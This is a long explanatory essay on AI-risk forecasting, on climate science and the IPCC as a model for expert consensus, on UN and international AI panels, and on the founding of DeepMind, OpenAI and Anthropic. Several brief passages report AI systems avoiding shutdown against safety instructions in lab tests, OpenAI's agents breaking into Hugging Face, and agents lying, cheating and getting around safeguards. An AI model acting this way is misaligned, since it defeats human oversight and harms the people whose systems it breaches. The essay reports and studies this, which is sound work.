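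Researchers expected their own job to be automated last of all the tasks on the list, in about 80 years. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of the leading AI companies wrote that those companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The Attack Surface reports that 20 of the 25 people one interviewer spoke to ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 2016, by contrast, half of the researchers thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was unlikely to be broadly correct.

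Not every forecast has failed. The 2016 respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2026, and machines still don't. LeCun could also reply that he would expect language models to do well at mathematics, because it consists of symbols on a page, and that a robot that could run a household would be better evidence against him.

But the errors on mathematics and AI research were large and in the same direction, and they affected what people did. Researchers who think dangerous machines are 80 years away can sensibly study something else first. Many who accepted Russell's argument in 2016 probably put it aside because of a date that was badly wrong. These errors are also a reason to distrust the 5%, which could be too high or too low.

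### Acting on it

Few researchers have changed their working lives as much as Hinton, who left his job at Google, or Bengio, who switched his research to AI safety and in 2025 founded a non-profit, LawZero, to pursue it.

Some researchers have since given high probabilities of human extinction. According to Klainerman, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the chance of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, one of the first grant recipients in 2015, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". All three had specialised in safety for years, so their views don't show how far the rest of the field has moved.

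The signatories of the July 2026 statement extended well beyond safety specialists and included the chief scientist of OpenAI. They asked for the government's help but did not promise to slow down themselves. John Schulman, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and is now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. He added that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

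## Is climate science a good model for building consensus on AI risk?

AI researchers' estimates of the danger range from effectively zero to about 50%, so a government that asks them what to expect gets no clear answer. Climate scientists once had a similar problem, but they eventually produced joint statements that nearly every government accepted, even though the danger was uncertain. Several people now want to copy the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that writes those statements.

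### Ninety-four years

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius published the first estimate of how much the carbon dioxide from burning coal might warm the planet. He calculated that doubling the gas in the air would raise temperatures by 5 or 6 °C. He expected this to take thousands of years and later looked forward to better weather in cold countries, so he didn't mean his estimate as a warning. For decades, most scientists who considered the idea thought that the oceans would absorb the extra gas or that it would make little difference. They had no good measurements of carbon dioxide in the air until 1958, when Charles Keeling began recording it at an observatory in Hawaii and found that it rose every year.

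In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences asked nine scientists, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, to check the existing computer models of the climate. One team's models showed about 2 °C of warming for doubled carbon dioxide, and another's about 4 °C. Charney's group could find no overlooked effect that would cancel the warming. It allowed half a degree of error at each end, which gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The meteorologist Verner Suomi wrote in the report's foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

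Scientists from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria, in October 1985. They concluded that methane and other gases would add to the effect of carbon dioxide, and that by the 2030s the combined effect could commit the world to as much warming as a doubling of carbon dioxide would. They urged governments to start considering a treaty. The Puerto Rico conference of 2015 was similar in that an invited group of experts issued a joint statement, but its letter did not describe the danger or give a date, as the Villach scientists had.

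Some governments, including the US government, did not want to leave the next step to scientists who spoke only for themselves. In 1988 two UN agencies set up the IPCC, in which governments are the members and scientists write the reports. Its first assessment came out in 1990, 94 years after Arrhenius's paper.

Even then, the scientists did not agree on everything. They were certain that emissions would warm the planet, but thought it would probably take another decade or more to detect the effect clearly. In 2001 the IPCC called it "likely" that people had caused most of the recent warming. It changed this to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013, and in 2021 it called human influence on the climate unequivocal. Governments had adopted the UN climate treaty in 1992, before scientists had reached most of this agreement.

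### How 195 governments agree on a sentence

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani describes the IPCC's method as a possible model for AI. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors for their expertise while balancing regions, disciplines and genders. The authors divide into three working groups, which cover the physical science, the effects of warming, and ways to limit it. They meet repeatedly and argue rather than voting, and they revise their drafts after several rounds of outside review.

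Where the evidence is uncertain, IPCC reports use words with fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%. These definitions keep readers from interpreting the same word differently, but the words can still mislead. In surveys, the typical AI researcher gives a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. That is "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, and an official who sees that label might not consider the risk further.

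Government representatives and scientists approve each report's Summary for Policymakers together, line by line. The scientists can veto any change that misstates the science. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) counts 195 participating governments and argues that this procedure secures their political support. A government that has accepted every sentence can't easily dismiss the science at the next negotiation. But approval is slow and gives governments a chance to soften whatever they dislike.

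It is also unclear what an agreed sentence in an IPCC report represents. *Scientific Consensus-seeking* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) found that some people involved in the IPCC think it states the least that nearly all the scientists can accept, while others think it captures the full range of expert opinion. The rules allow a dissenting minority to file its own report, but this rarely happens.

The difference mattered in 2007, when the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, because the IPCC thought too little was known about it. The climate scientist James Hansen called the result troublingly conservative. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that governments now needed a full exploration of the uncertainties more than consensus.

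This objection is more serious for AI than it was for sea level. A coastal planner who gets only the middle of the range still learns something useful. But the case for worrying about AI has always been about an outcome that most researchers consider improbable, and a search for agreement tends to leave out such outcomes. Bommasani concedes this and adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

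### What the 97% is a percentage of

In 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes examined the abstracts of 928 papers on climate change published between 1993 and 2003. Three quarters of them accepted, explicitly or implicitly, that people were warming the planet, and none rejected the idea. The rest dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position.

John Cook and colleagues did the same on a larger scale in 2013 and produced the figure most people have heard. They sorted 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 by whether the authors accepted that humans were causing global warming.

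| Position on human-caused warming | Abstracts |
|---|---|
| Endorses it | 3,896 |
| Takes no position | 7,930 |
| Rejects it | 78 |
| Uncertain | 40 |

The 97% is the share of endorsements among the abstracts that took a position:

$$\frac{3{,}896}{3{,}896 + 78 + 40} \approx 0.97$$

Only 33% of all the abstracts endorsed the consensus. Critics have complained about this, but a paper on measuring clouds doesn't need to restate the cause of global warming, just as most biology papers don't mention that evolution happened. Cook and colleagues also asked authors to classify their own papers. About 1,200 replied, and the endorsement rate among papers that took a position was again 97%.

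So the figure describes papers, not scientists. It measures agreement that people are causing warming, though most of the endorsing abstracts didn't specify how much of the warming was due to people. It doesn't measure how many scientists expect a catastrophe.

A similar count for AI would be easy to misuse. Most machine learning papers are about making something work and take no position on whether people might lose control of AI. Many of those that do take a position come from researchers who entered the subject because they were worried, so a high percentage of agreement among them would mostly reflect who chose to write. The closest counterpart to Cook's question would be whether AI systems sometimes pursue goals that their developers didn't intend. Researchers probably agree widely on that by now, but their agreement doesn't establish how likely extinction is, just as the 97% doesn't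 establish how high the sea will rise.

### Does hearing about agreement change minds?

One reason to want a consensus is that it might persuade people. Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed the gateway belief model to explain how this works, and tested it on about 1,100 Americans in 2015. In this model, someone who learns that 97% of climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming first revises their estimate of how many agree. This makes them more confident that warming is real and that people are causing it, which makes them more worried and, in turn, more willing to support action.

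At the first step, people who saw the message raised their estimate of scientific agreement by about 13 percentage points. The effects at the later steps were much smaller. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, reanalysed the data and objected that people who saw the message were not significantly more supportive of action than those who didn't. Van der Linden and colleagues replied that the message affects support indirectly, through the other beliefs, and they found the same pattern in a later study of more than 6,000 Americans.

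Both sides can be right about the numbers, because an effect shrinks at every step of a chain. Suppose a message shifts people's estimate of agreement by half a standard deviation. If a fifth of that reaches their beliefs about the climate, and a third of the remainder reaches their support for policy, the final effect is

$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.33 \approx 0.03$$

standard deviations. (The fractions here are only illustrations.) That could be real and still be too small for most experiments to detect, or for a politician to notice.

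In 2024 Bojana Većkalov and colleagues published a test of the idea on 10,527 people in 27 countries. The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations. It moved beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 and worry by about 0.05, and had no direct effect on support for public action. If you picked one person at random who saw the message and one who didn't, the first would give the higher estimate of agreement about 63% of the time and hold the stronger belief about 53% of the time. With no effect, both figures would be 50%. A second version of the message, which added that most scientists consider climate change a crisis, worked no better.

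These experiments may understate the value of agreement, since each tested a single message on people who might have heard about the science for years. The message had a larger effect on people who were less familiar with it, and it did not backfire among those who distrusted climate scientists. Learning that experts agree also changed behaviour in a Czech experiment during the covid pandemic. Most people guessed that about half of doctors trusted the vaccines, when the real figure was 90%. Telling them this raised vaccination by about 4 percentage points, and the effect lasted for months. But they had a simple way to act on what they learned, which people worried about the climate or AI usually lack.

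People warning about AI risk would have a harder message to write. They could honestly say that half of the researchers who answered a survey put the chance of disaster at 5% or more, but that is not a consensus, and some listeners would find it reassuring. The insider strategy was also aimed mainly at researchers and officials, who may react differently from people taking an online survey.

### Where the comparison came from

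Early advocates seem to have rarely used climate science as a model. The organisers of the Asilomar meetings in 2009 and 2017 were thinking of molecular biologists, and Russell spoke of biological weapons, nuclear physics and fusion. When Dafoe and Russell mentioned climate change in 2016, they were discussing distant dangers, not how climate scientists had come to agree.

Politicians took up the IPCC as a model a little later. French President Emmanuel Macron called for an AI version in 2018, and that December France and Canada announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. It became the Global Partnership on AI, a forum for responsible AI in general. In October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called again for an AI counterpart to the IPCC in a Financial Times article. The conferences of 2015 and 2017 collected endorsements,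 and the slower work of assessing evidence began afterwards, mostly at the request of governments. It would therefore be unfair to judge the conferences as failed attempts to build an IPCC for AI.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest thing to an IPCC assessment of AI risk. Governments commissioned it at a summit in Britain in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio led the work. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Its 96 experts included an advisory panel with members nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. A second edition followed in February 2026.

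The governments did not negotiate the text line by line. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, the writers should work towards consensus but also explain where and why experts disagree, and they may note dissenting views. Sources don't have to be peer-reviewed. According to Bommasani, the writers select them for originality, impact and openness about methods and limitations. This process let them finish the first full edition in under 15 months, whereas an IPCC cycle takes six or seven years.

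Bommasani considers this the best available summary of the evidence, but points out that its main purpose is to summarise. It can report existing agreement, but it has no procedure for bringing together people who disagree and narrowing their dispute.

### The UN panel

The United Nations has since created a body much closer in form to the IPCC, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly established the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than for their governments. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Bommasani had thought that President Trump's hostile remarks at the United Nations might jeopardize the panel's role, but it first met in March 2026.

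Governments had argued about how much influence to keep over the panel. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had recommended a design that combined scientific rigour with political legitimacy, two aims that conflict. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance, while richer countries fervently opposed any channel for government influence. The compromise spared the panel line-by-line approval but gave it no rules of procedure. Whereas the IPCC's member governments wrote its rules, the AI panel has to write its own while producing a report every year.

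On 1 July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report for every government. Its topics range from crop forecasts to child safety, but several findings bear directly on AI risk. The panel wrote that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems "are lacking", and that some systems in laboratory tests had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. The shutdown finding is close to what Omohundro predicted for his chess robot.

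The UN panel also described an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to act but may get it too late. In 1979, Suomi gave much the same warning about the climate.

In September the panel issued a shorter brief on an incident from just that summer, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), found that three conditions for losing control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable.

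The UN panel's preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the panel is supposed to document disagreement as well as agreement, but readers can't see who disagreed about what. They want the panel to use calibrated terms like the IPCC's, explain how it chose its topics, and publish its members' financial interests. Dignum served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so she can't easily be accused of hostility to the project.

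The complaint about disagreement seems justified for AI risk. The panel gives examples of questions that science can't yet answer with confidence, including the effects of AI on jobs, productivity and biological weapons. But the examples don't include loss of control, although experts are deeply divided about it.

The two international reports are also not independent of each other. Bengio led the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the panel that wrote the other. At least four more of the panel's 40 members, Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf, contributed to the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, and the panel cites the 2026 edition as evidence. Such overlap is normal in science, and the IPCC also reuses authors, but it means that someone who already believes the first report should not become much more confident after reading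 the second.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls its next annual report its first comprehensive one. The report is due in time for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*.

### Could a conference do it?

In 2025, before the UN panel had formed, Bommasani proposed NeurIPS as an alternative venue for building consensus. It is the largest gathering of AI researchers, with over 16,000 people attending in person in 2024. Bommasani argued that politicians dominate AI summits, while NeurIPS has the reputation to represent the field and the power to bring it together.

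He suggested starting with small experiments. NeurIPS could appoint a standing group to work on disputed questions through the year, invite papers that try to resolve conflicting evidence, and hold debates with a survey of the audience before and after. Topics might include which tests of AI systems are good enough to base a law on, and whether governments should regulate models by the computing power used to train them. The Biden administration had set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and researchers disagreed about whether such a threshold is any guide to danger at all.

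Bommasani expected two objections. Many researchers think a scientific conference should keep out of policy. He replied that NeurIPS already accepts policy papers and has often widened its scope. Others think the field is too divided. He answered that climate scientists had also disagreed vehemently, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on how to measure something. For example, someone who expects AI to replace all human labour soon and someone who considers it a normal technology might both accept the same test of whether a model can write malware.

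This is a sensible way to begin, but it works because its questions are easier than the one the advocates raised. Researchers could agree completely on how to run a test and still disagree about whether a system that passes will stay under control. NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from AI companies. Bommasani acknowledges this but thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage it. Such rules, which work well when a few reviewers have a conflict, are less effective when much of the field does.

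### Where AI differs

Agreement among experts is good evidence only under some conditions. De Pryck and Hulme take three from the philosopher Boaz Miller: the experts share standards of evidence, different kinds of evidence support the same conclusion, and the people who agree come from varied backgrounds. Climate science meets these conditions fairly well, though not perfectly, while the field of AI risk has trouble meeting each of them.

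Climate scientists share a physical model. To a good approximation, the warming that eventually results from a rise in carbon dioxide is

$$\Delta T = S \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)$$

where $C_0$ and $C$ are the concentrations before and after, and $S$ is the warming from each doubling. Going from 280 parts per million, the level before industry, to 420 gives about 1.8 °C if $S$ is 3. Charney's lowest value for $S$ gives 0.9 °C and his highest gives 2.6 °C. Two scientists who disagree about the warming can trace much of their dispute to $S$, then to the behaviour of clouds, and then go and measure clouds.

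Nobody has a formula like this for AI. An investigator can use the UN panel's three conditions to decide what to look for, but not to calculate a probability. LeCun and Hinton disagree about whether a capable machine would seek control at all, not just about the value of an agreed quantity, and no measurement of present systems will settle that to both men's satisfaction. Laboratory tests and the Hugging Face incident both fit the older theoretical argument, so there is now more than one kind of evidence, but all of it concerns systems much weaker than the ones people fear.

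It is also unclear whose agreement would count. The relevant experts on climate are the people who study it, but on AI risk they could be people who build the largest models, people who study their safety, or people who know how institutions control dangerous technology. The choice of experts partly determines the answer, as it did in Müller and Bostrom's poll.

The result of a consensus process also depends on when it takes place. If governments had set up an AI counterpart to the IPCC in 2009, it would probably have resembled the AAAI panel, with the same sort of eminent members, and would have reported that the experts were sceptical. A consensus process gives governments the experts' best current judgement, which people who are sure of the answer in advance may not like.

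Climate science was also more independent of industry than AI research is. Oil companies did employ climate scientists, and from the late 1970s Exxon's scientists forecast the warming quite accurately while the company publicly stressed the doubts. But most IPCC authors worked for universities and governments, and could measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission. Much of the best AI research happens inside the companies that sell AI. Oweke counts four of the UN panel's 40 members whose primary jobs are at big American technology firms. Tucker and colleagues add that the panel warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems, but relies heavily on evidence from developers for its claims about what AI can do.

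An oil company gained nothing by exaggerating global warming, but an AI company may play down a danger to avoid regulation or exaggerate it to make its product seem powerful. A listener therefore can't correct for an AI company's self-interest simply by assuming that things are worse than the company admits.

### Can agreement come in time?

The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At the slower rate, that length would double 12 times over a seven-year IPCC cycle, an increase of roughly 4,000-fold. Even in one year, it would grow about threefold at the slower rate and eightfold at the faster one. The trend may not last, but while it does, an annual report will describe systems considerably weaker than those in use when the next edition appears.

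A 2026 essay on Planned Obsolescence, a blog that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra started with the journalist Kelsey Piper, asks whether science can keep up. It compares science to a court, which excludes rumours about the defendant even when they are informative. Scientists likewise exclude much suggestive evidence, so they reach the truth later than some far-sighted individuals. Arrhenius was about 80 years ahead of anything like a consensus on global warming.

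The author is very worried about AI but still defends these strict rules, because politicians who could act on any argument they found persuasive would be more likely to ban vaccines than to pass well-designed AI safety laws. But the delay these rules cause could be fatal in the case of AI.

It can be hard for research to keep up with AI. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in which early 2025 AI tools seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to study the tools of late 2025, the design no longer worked, because programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on for fear of having to do their usual tasks without AI.

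But the essay's conclusion is hopeful. Ten or fifteen years ago, people could only speculate about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet and let them run unsupervised. All of that has happened, and researchers now have thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards. The essay doesn't predict evidence as solid as the case that tobacco causes lung cancer, but it does see a real chance of enough agreement to support serious technical standards. Rapid progress in AI might also speed up the science.

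The UN panel's September brief gives some support to this hope, since 40 people from around the world agreed on an account of a new incident within months. But agreeing on an incident is easier than agreeing on a forecast. The evidence that would convince the remaining sceptics may come only from systems that are already dangerous, so governments that wait for agreement on the scale of the climate consensus may not get it until those systems exist.

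### Agreement and emissions

Even if AI researchers came to agree about the danger, the climate record suggests that this would not be enough. In 2024 the world emitted over 60% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than in 1990, the year of the first IPCC assessment. Scientists had convinced governments that emissions were dangerous, but cutting them still cost money, and each country gained if the others made the cuts. Companies racing to build AI face the same problem, even if they agree about the danger.

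The usual reply is that climate policy would have been weaker without the consensus. Velasco and colleagues credit the IPCC's assessments with laying the scientific foundation for the Paris Agreement of 2015. Since then, the warming that analysts expect by 2100 under existing policies has fallen from more than 3 °C to somewhat less. Cheaper solar panels and batteries explain much of that, but governments had subsidised both partly because of what scientists told them. Nobody can know what would have happened without the IPCC, but negotiators who still had to argue about whether warming was real would probably have achieved even less.

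Governments have also acted with less agreement than this. They signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that those chemicals were causing the hole over Antarctica. It helped that only a few companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes. Only a few companies make the most capable AI systems too, but none has a safe substitute to sell.

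## Did courting AI companies restrain them?

Many of the people who built the leading AI companies were worried about AI. DeepMind's three founders helped organise the Puerto Rico conference. Elon Musk paid for most of the research grants that followed it and then co-founded OpenAI. Leaders of both companies attended the meeting that adopted the Asilomar principle against cutting corners on safety. Advocates of the insider strategy treated these people as allies, and some did want limits on what their companies could do. The limits they tried to build into their companies mostly failed, although the race among those companies had begun before the strategy did.

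### DeepMind's condition of sale

DeepMind is a good early test because its founders took the danger seriously before there were conferences about it. When Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman were looking for money in 2010, Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, who invested £1.4 million with his venture capital firm. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise et al., 2023) describes founders who believed that understanding the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. Hassabis told employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he considered the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous.

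He changed his mind when large companies started buying AI researchers. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students auctioned themselves, and Google beat Baidu with a bid of $44 million. Google and Facebook then tried to buy DeepMind. Its founders required that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any artificial general intelligence (AGI) it built. Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders more money but refused these conditions, so they sold to Google in January 2014.

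The founders gave up money to get oversight, which is much better evidence of sincerity than signing a mild letter. But the board first met on 14 August 2015, more than 18 months after the sale, at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026) lists Musk, Hassabis, Google's Larry Page and Eric Schmidt, and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman as participants. According to the same timeline, the board never met again, and Musk concluded that the whole thing was "basically bullshit".

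Musk was hardly a neutral judge. Seven weeks earlier he had agreed by email to help start a rival laboratory, and Hoffman later joined that laboratory's board. So three of the five people at the meeting worked for Google or its subsidiary, and the other two ended up with its main competitor. Google may have stopped holding meetings for that reason, though there is no document that confirms it. (R&D World seems to place the meeting before May 2015, but Metz and colleagues give the exact date and had three sources familiar with the meeting.)

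Outsiders couldn't check any of this, because DeepMind wouldn't say who the board's members were or what they discussed. In January 2016 a Guardian reporter asked Hassabis whether DeepMind would publish anything about the board, and he replied that it was "progressing very well". According to the newspaper's article, reposted as *Deep Mind* (2018), this was the only on-the-record answer it had received after asking many times.

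DeepMind's leaders later tried to win back some independence by proposing a partial spin-off or a legal structure like those non-profits use. But the founders had lost their bargaining power when they sold the company to Google, which had paid more than $500 million for it and was still covering its losses. In 2021 Hassabis told employees that the talks had failed and that an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Invezz's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (2021).

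### Did OpenAI begin in Puerto Rico?

Yudkowsky recalled in 2023 that he had seen Musk at the Puerto Rico conference and hoped that powerful people were finally noticing the danger. He said that OpenAI came out of the conference instead. The timing alone makes this plausible, since OpenAI launched eleven months later. The Future of Life Institute's group photograph also shows Ilya Sutskever and Paul Christiano, who both later worked at OpenAI.

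But the idea for the laboratory came from Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator and doesn't seem to have been in Puerto Rico. On 25 February 2015, in a blog post called *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. On 25 May, he emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether people could be stopped from developing AI and thought they almost certainly couldn't. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI".

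The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages released during Musk's lawsuit against the company. On 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan. Seven to ten researchers would start work in a spare building, safety would be "a first-class requirement", and five people, including Musk, Bill Gates and Altman, would govern the project. Altman also proposed holding back a letter about regulation until the laboratory was running, when he expected more people to support it. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

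Musk gave a different explanation in court in 2026. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist,'" he testified, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. Musk claimed Page had said it would be fine if AI wiped out humanity as long as the AI survived. Metz and colleagues date the insult to an argument at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan by then, so either Page had used the word before or the insult only strengthened Musk's decision. Musk's distrust of Page was certainly older than that argument. Before Google bought DeepMind, he had spent an hour on Skype during a party in Los Angeles trying to talk Hassabis out of the sale.

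Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI didn't settle why he and Altman had founded the company, because the jury decided that he had sued too late. The jury took less than two hours to reach that verdict on 18 May 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*.

There is no direct evidence that the conference led Musk to start OpenAI. None of the compiled emails from May 2015 to September 2016 mentions the conference, but this proves little because the lawyers and OpenAI chose which emails to release. Musk also remembers having "many dinners" about AI in 2015, according to Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who covered the trial, and some of these may have continued conversations from Puerto Rico. The conference probably helped people get to know each other, but Altman said he wanted a new laboratory because of Google, and Musk said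 he wanted one because of Page.

### Yudkowsky's charge

In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had wrecked a "nascent spirit of cooperation" among AI developers. He added that nobody involved had ever done anything else as important. In his view, the founders had misunderstood the problem, because they wanted to spread powerful AI widely for fear that a small elite would control it, when nobody knew how to make it safe in anyone's hands.

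The argument about cooperation is partly arithmetic. Suppose that people survive only if every leading laboratory holds back a dangerous system, and that each one independently has an 80% chance of doing so. With one laboratory, the chance of survival is 80%. With two it is 64%, and with five it is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

With these illustrative numbers, adding a second laboratory with a 95% chance of holding back would lower the chance that every laboratory holds back from 80% to 76%. But if it took the place of a careless laboratory with a 50% chance of holding back, it would raise that chance from 40% to 76%. So it matters a great deal whether OpenAI was an extra competitor or took the place of a worse one.

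People argued about this in the LessWrong discussion *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*. One commenter who agreed with Yudkowsky pointed out that OpenAI had also published its methods. Its research on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with more data and computing power, had shown other companies what to build and given investors a reason to pay for it. The commenter conceded that all this would probably have happened eventually.

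Others doubted that there had been much cooperation to lose. One noted that people barely cooperate on nuclear weapons, carbon emissions and vaccines, and expected cooperation on AI to be harder because AI needed so little capital. But AI has turned out to need a lot of capital. In a post defending itself against Musk, OpenAI (2024) says it realized in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power. Fewer groups can afford to build a technology that expensive, which should make agreement easier.

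A better reply was that DeepMind had far more resources, so if it had been the first to discover how much language models improve with size, it might have built a dangerous system very quickly. On this view, OpenAI had less money and so gave everyone an earlier look at what was coming. Another commenter compared publishing research to the inspections that helped the United States and Russia reduce their nuclear arsenals, since a company that knows how far ahead its rivals are can risk slowing down. The answer was that leading companies can inform each other without informing the whole world.

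Yudkowsky's charge is weakest in assuming that the companies were cooperating. Google, Microsoft and Baidu bid against each other for Hinton in 2012. At the time of the Puerto Rico conference, DeepMind's ethics board hadn't met, and the rivals who signed the letter there had not agreed to give anything up. Yudkowsky's reasoning would also make him partly responsible for DeepMind, because he introduced Hassabis to Thiel.

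His claim that OpenAI made the race worse is better supported. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google rushed to release its own chatbot.

### Two accounts of the same companies

Supporters of the insider strategy can argue that respected researchers had made AI risk a legitimate subject, so companies could hire safety teams without embarrassment. In this account, the teams had a shared vocabulary, and their bosses could admit the danger in public. In 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI, as did Sutskever and Legg.

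A critic can argue that fear of AI gave ambitious people a reason to build it first and a noble purpose that attracted talent. Emails from OpenAI's founders support much of this. In November 2015 Greg Brockman wanted the announcement of OpenAI to shift discussion towards "humanity winning", and thought this was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. When the founders heard that DeepMind was about to make counteroffers, Altman reported that his recruits were saying DeepMind unfortunately didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

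The appeal seems to have worked. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founding researchers, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, while OpenAI paid its founding team $275,000 and some stock in Y Combinator. (That salary included a raise of $100,000, which the company gave everyone the day after the launch, so the founders didn't rely on idealism alone.)

Even OpenAI's openness was partly a way to recruit. In January 2016 someone warned Musk by email that giving AI away might be very dangerous. Sutskever replied to the founders that they could stop sharing the science as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for now "for recruitment purposes", and Musk agreed.

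The founders also came to treat winning as part of safety. Musk warned in February 2016 that without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind". In July 2017 Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI". He included the best results in the field every year, an increase from 600 to 5,000 graphics chips, more staff and an "overwhelming hardware advantage", but not safety research.

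To raise money, OpenAI set up a for-profit company and took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. Amodei, who led the work on its language models, thought this was too commercial. He and some colleagues asked the board to remove Altman, and when that failed, they left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic later accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google. Its founding can be seen favourably, as safety-minded people creating a more careful company, or less favourably, as the same people adding a third competitor.

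Public statements can't show which story is right, because a chief executive who calls AI a threat to humanity may be explaining why the company is careful or why it has to win. Better evidence would come from cases where a company gave something up to be cautious. The favourable story would be more believable if safety teams had repeatedly persuaded their companies to delay profitable systems for months while rivals released theirs, with no law or lawsuit forcing the delay. But if companies with worried founders spent and released as fast as companies without them, that would support the darker story. Facebook would be a useful comparison, since Zuckerberg had refused DeepMind's conditions.

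The effect of OpenAI's noble purpose also depends on what its idealistic recruits would otherwise have done. If they would have worked in universities or outside AI, it sped up the whole industry. But the emails suggest that at least a few would probably have worked on AI at a large company anyway. Zaremba had the offer from Facebook, John Schulman had one from DeepMind, and Ian Goodfellow, whom OpenAI was trying to hire, was at Google. For these people, the mission changed which laboratory got them more than it changed how many researchers the industry had. That weakens the darker story's claim about talent, but not its claim about the reason to race.

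### Stay or leave

By the autumn of 2026, executives and researchers at AI companies increasingly saw a race they could not safely slow on their own, according to Axios. It quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes. Employees of several laboratories had already appealed to the US government in July.

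Amodei's position is especially significant because he founded a company to be more careful than the one he had left. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he calls for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

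A company can impose most of these rules on itself, apart from the government's veto. Amodei's wish for a law suggests he doubts that careful companies can hold back for long if their rivals don't. It could also suggest that he expects the rules to hurt his rivals more than Anthropic. Either way, the person running the company is asking outsiders to restrain it.

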